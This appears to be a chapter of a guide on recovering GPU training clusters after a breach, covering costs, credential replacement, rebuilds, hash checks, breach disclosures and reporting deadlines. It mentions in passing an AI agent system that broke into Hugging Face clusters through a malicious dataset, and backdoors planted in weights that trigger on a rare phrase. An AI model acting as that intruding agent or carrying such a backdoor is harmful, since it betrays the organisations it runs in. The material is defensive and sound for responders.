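Isolating one node in a large training run usually stops all of them. Suppose a run uses 1,000 GPUs at $3 each per hour, or $3,000 an hour in total. Responders have found an intruder on a neighbouring machine that shares storage with the run, and they need 24 hours to check the training nodes thoroughly.

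The team first has to decide whether to save a model checkpoint before stopping the job. The job saves one every two hours, so stopping without saving could lose up to $6,000 of work. Saving takes five minutes and costs $250 in GPU time, which is worth it unless the intruder is copying or altering the weights at that moment. The team should save the new checkpoint to a new location and turn off the automatic deletion of older ones. They can't trust the new checkpoint yet, because the nodes that wrote it may be compromised.

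The main choices for the next 24 hours are these:

| Choice | Cost if the training nodes are clean | Cost if the intruder is on them |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and check | $72,000 for idle GPUs | $72,000 for idle GPUs |
| Keep running | Nothing | $72,000 of work to repeat, plus any further harm |
| Continue elsewhere, at $5 per GPU-hour | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Continuing the run on another cluster means paying $120,000 for the new GPUs and $72,000 for the idle ones, but it produces $72,000 worth of training. The net cost is $48,000 more than that of stopping, so continuing makes sense only if a day's delay would cost more than that. The new cluster also needs its own credentials, clean images and a checkpoint the team trusts. If it shares storage or keys with the old cluster, the intruder may be able to get into the new one too.

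Whether to stop or keep running depends on the chance that the intruder is on the training nodes, *p*, and on the further harm they could do in a day, *H*, such as stealing the weights. Stopping is cheaper on average when *p* × ($72,000 + *H*) is more than $72,000, which is never the case if only computing time is at stake. If *H* is $2 million, stopping is cheaper when *p* is above about 3.5%, and if *H* is $500,000, when *p* is above about 12.6%.

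Suppose that *H* is $2 million and the responders put *p* at 10%. Keeping the run going would cost $207,200 on average, against $72,000 for stopping. A two-hour pause for a quick check of every node's processes and connections might be better than either. Assume that the check finds 80% of intrusions and raises no false alarms:

- The pause costs $6,000.
- There is an 8% chance that the check finds the intruder and the GPUs stay idle for another 22 hours. This adds $5,280 on average.
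- There is a 2% chance that the check misses the intruder and the run continues. This adds $41,320 on average.

The total is $52,600. The quick check has to find at least 70% of intrusions to be a better choice than a full day's stop, which is hard to achieve if the intruder may have installed a rootkit.

Responders can also reduce *H* by blocking the training nodes' internet access while the run continues, since these nodes mostly need to reach only storage and each other. If this lowers *H* to $500,000, the two-hour check followed by continued training costs only $22,600 on average.

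Nobody will know the true values of *p* and *H* during an incident. It helps if a manager has already set a rough figure for *H* and agreed that responders will stop the run, whatever the estimates, if an intruder has administrator access on a training node or control of the scheduler, or if weights are leaving the organisation. For small jobs the arithmetic hardly matters. Job A on the invented five-node cluster uses 16 GPUs, so stopping it for a day costs $1,152 at the same price, and the responders should save a checkpoint and stop it.

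### Closing the entry point and replacing credentials

Recovery starts with closing off the way the intruder got in, because otherwise they can break into the rebuilt nodes too. The investigators of node 5 couldn't tell whether the engineer or a malicious web page had submitted job E, so the operator has to address both possibilities. The operator needs to upgrade Ray to remove the browser flaw, check each user's identity before accepting a job, replace the engineer's credentials, and rebuild his laptop.

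An attack on Railway, which hosts customers' applications, shows how closing one route can leave another open. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) describe in *Incident Report* how an intruder broke partway out of a build environment on 20 October and read a credential that the build servers used. An alert about odd requests to the image registry reached an engineer six and a half hours later, at 13:58 UTC. Railway halted builds at 17:03, replaced the credential at 17:28 and reopened builds once it believed it had contained the intruder.

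But the intruder already had a copy of Railway's source code, which made it much easier to find further weaknesses. Railway halted builds again at 07:22 the next morning and removed the intruder at 09:24. That evening, it cancelled every user session and token.

Railway had intended the stolen credential only for finishing builds, but an internal task scheduler also accepted it as a trusted client's credential. An operator who decides which credentials to replace based on what they can access should therefore test each one's access as well as check its intended use. If the intruder copied source code, every secret and internal address in it also belongs on the replacement list.

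Responders should cancel an old credential immediately, but issue its replacement only once there is a clean machine to hold it. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, examined two organisations' keys that intruders had stolen from hosting companies. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes of the theft. The replacement should wait because an intruder who is still on the old machine can steal it as well. The service will be down between the two steps.

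Railway's customers faced a worse version of this problem. Nearly 31 hours after the first alert, Railway published *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), which told all users to replace every stored secret immediately. Railway had also paused deployments, so customers couldn't release new versions of their applications. A customer who cancelled a key might have had no way to give the running application a new one. Railway also asked AI companies to cancel exposed keys themselves, which was sensible because thieves use them quickly. Unauthorised use of the stolen keys cost about $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

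Deleting a key from a gateway's settings doesn't cancel it, so anyone with a copy can still use it. Northflank told customers to revoke keys with the provider that issued them. Braintrust, whose product stores customers' AI keys, recommended checking timestamps to confirm that keys had been replaced, according to SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence*. A timestamp shows only that the setting changed, so it is better to check that the provider rejects the old key by trying it.

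Operators also have to look for credentials that the intruder added. The SANS Institute describes a March 2026 attack on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which the intruder stole model keys, used $600,000 of model credits, and added an SSH key to keep access to the compromised machine. Replacing the stolen keys would not have removed the SSH key.

For cloud roles, the operator also needs to revoke temporary keys. AWS can be made to reject all of a role's keys issued before a chosen time. This blocks an intruder with stolen keys, but it also blocks legitimate nodes until they fetch new ones, so a training job that uses the same role may fail. The new credentials should be harder to reuse across machines. CISA (2025) recommends a unique password for each local administrator account and no plain-text credentials on hosts.

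### Rebuilding the machines

Rebuilding starts with the control plane, because it decides what the compute nodes run. An intruder with administrator rights could have added scheduled jobs, extra permissions or an admission module that changes every new pod. The safest approach is to build a new control plane and load only reviewed definitions. If the intruder could read the old control plane's disks, they may also have copied the private key that signs the cluster's certificates. Kubernetes can't revoke individual certificates, so the operator has to replace the certificate authority.

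If a node is a rented virtual machine, the operator can delete it once nobody needs it as evidence and create a new one from a trusted image, which replaces both the disk and the boot files. On the organisation's own hardware, the operator has to wipe the drives and reinstall the boot loader, kernel and initramfs, where a rootkit like SANSAR's can survive. If the intruder had administrator rights, the operator also needs to check or reinstall the firmware of the motherboard, BMC, network adapters and GPUs.

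A trusted image is one the organisation built before the earliest possible break-in, or has since rebuilt on a clean machine from reviewed source. An old image may be free of malware but still contain the flaw that let the intruder in, so it needs current updates before use. Shared home folders should stay disconnected until someone has checked them for altered scripts.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company recovered after an AI agent system broke into several of its clusters. The system got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processed it. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that let the dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced credentials and tightened its admission controls.

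The company also used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own infrastructure. An organisation that plans to run its own model for this work should keep some GPUs outside the cluster it might have to isolate.

### Checking images, data and weights

Clean nodes can still load a harmful file. Before restarting work, the operator compares each file with a hash from before the break-in, kept where the intruder couldn't change it:

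| Item | Where to find a trusted hash | What to do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Container images | The build system's records | Rebuild from reviewed source, with fixed package versions |
| Code | Developers' own copies of the repository | Review every change since the earliest possible break-in |
| Datasets | A list of file hashes in a separate account | Download public data again and restore the rest from an older backup |
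| Model checkpoints | The hash the job recorded when it saved the file | Return to an earlier trusted checkpoint and repeat the training |

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, not that it is safe. The malicious dataset at Hugging Face would have matched its own hash. A digital signature adds a record of who approved the file, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced guidance on signing machine-learning files. But if the intruder controlled the signing system, its signatures from that period can't be trusted.

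It is better to check a whole dataset than a sample, because a sample can easily miss a small number of changed files. If an intruder changed 1,000 files out of 100 million, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including even one of them. Reading 400 TB at 10 GB/s takes about 11 hours, which is reasonable if a model will train on the data for weeks.

Model checkpoints without a trusted hash are the hardest case. If the last trusted checkpoint is three days old, returning to it costs $216,000 in the 1,000-GPU example. Repeating a short stretch of training and comparing the weights may not reveal tampering in a newer checkpoint, because large GPU runs rarely reproduce exactly the same numbers and a small deliberate change could look like ordinary variation.

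Testing the model's behaviour takes less work but can't rule out tampering either, because an intruder could make the model misbehave only when a rare phrase appears. Unless the team can find an independent copy, it should keep the doubtful weights out of any product, though they may still be usable for isolated experiments. Loading a checkpoint in some formats can also run code contained in the file, so the team should first convert it on an isolated machine to a format that holds only numbers.

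The team should return the cluster to service in stages. It can start a few nodes without internet access and run a job on them whose results and GPU readings it already knows. If nothing unusual happens for a day or two, the team can add more nodes and open only the connections that jobs need.

### NVIDIA Brev and "no evidence of misuse"

Customers of a breached service have to decide how much to rebuild with far less information than the responders on node 5 had. One example is Brev, an NVIDIA service that developers use to set up GPU machines in the cloud. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* quotes the notice NVIDIA sent to affected customers. NVIDIA had found unauthorised activity on the platform between 4 and 20 October 2026, which may have exposed the SSH keys that Brev sets up. It replaced the keys on customers' machines and reported no evidence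 of improper use.

HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did not publish the method or extent of the attack. In an update on 2 November, Read and McCarthy added that the company had not shared any technical signs that customers could search for.

NVIDIA's statement could mean that its investigators examined the login records of every affected machine and found nothing unusual, or that they searched only Brev's own systems. The difference matters because the use of an SSH key is recorded mainly on the machine that accepts the login. Developers often delete rented GPU machines within days, which also deletes the login records. On machines that still exist, Ubuntu normally keeps those records for about five weeks, so by 2 November the entries from 4 October were close to expiring.

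The replacement keys should stop anyone from logging in with the old ones. They don't undo anything an intruder did in those 16 days, such as adding another key or copying a dataset. A Brev customer should look for logins with the old key from unfamiliar addresses between 4 October and the replacement, and check for added keys and scheduled tasks. If the records are missing, the customer should treat every secret on the machine as exposed.

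Misuse can also begin after the investigation. In the cases Read and McCarthy describe, the thieves at first sent only 14 to 120 requests a day with each stolen key, to check that it still worked. The owners normally used these keys heavily, so they could easily have missed the extra requests. Four days after the first test, the thieves began using one key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. A statement on the third day that there was no evidence of misuse might have been honest, but it would soon have been out of date.

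Findings about what was stolen can also change. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, disclosed unauthorised access to customer accounts in early October. About a month later, the company confirmed that the breach had affected secrets, datasets and incomplete models in a limited set of accounts. Railway's investigators could not identify which stored values the intruder had recovered, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026). The figure of 100,000 workspaces is therefore an upper limit.

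Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". The second claim is stronger, although the company did not explain how it had checked. The most useful statement would specify how much was searched, for example: "We examined login records from 940 of 1,000 machines and found no unfamiliar addresses. The other 60 machines no longer exist."

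### Official guidance and reporting deadlines

The main US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. It replaces Revision 2 and arranges its advice under the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risks. Isolating node 5, removing the intruder, preserving evidence and notifying regulators belong under Respond. Rebuilding nodes, checking backups before using them and confirming that restored systems work belong under Recover. Recording hashes before an incident belongs under Protect, and deciding who may stop a training run belongs under Govern.

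Revision 3 is general guidance, so operators have to work out the details for GPU clusters. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is specific to AI but mainly covers sharing incident information with the agency and its partners. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is closer to a plan for responders. The coalition, an industry group, says the framework's scope includes data pipelines, retrieval systems and agent workflows. These are worth adding to a recovery checklist because an intruder could alter the documents a model retrieves without touching its weights.

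Reporting deadlines often expire before recovery is complete. Under the EU's GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, though the European Commission proposed in 2025 to extend this to 96 hours, so operators should check the current rule. The EU's NIS2 directive covers many cloud and data-centre companies and requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have five days to report a serious security breach involving their most capable models, such as the theft of weights. Companies listed in the US have four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Once CISA's final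 rule takes effect, a US law called CIRCIA will give critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report. Operators also need to tell affected customers quickly, because they may have their own deadlines. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Fireworks breach exposed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a productivity software company, and that most of the transcripts could not be matched to a customer.
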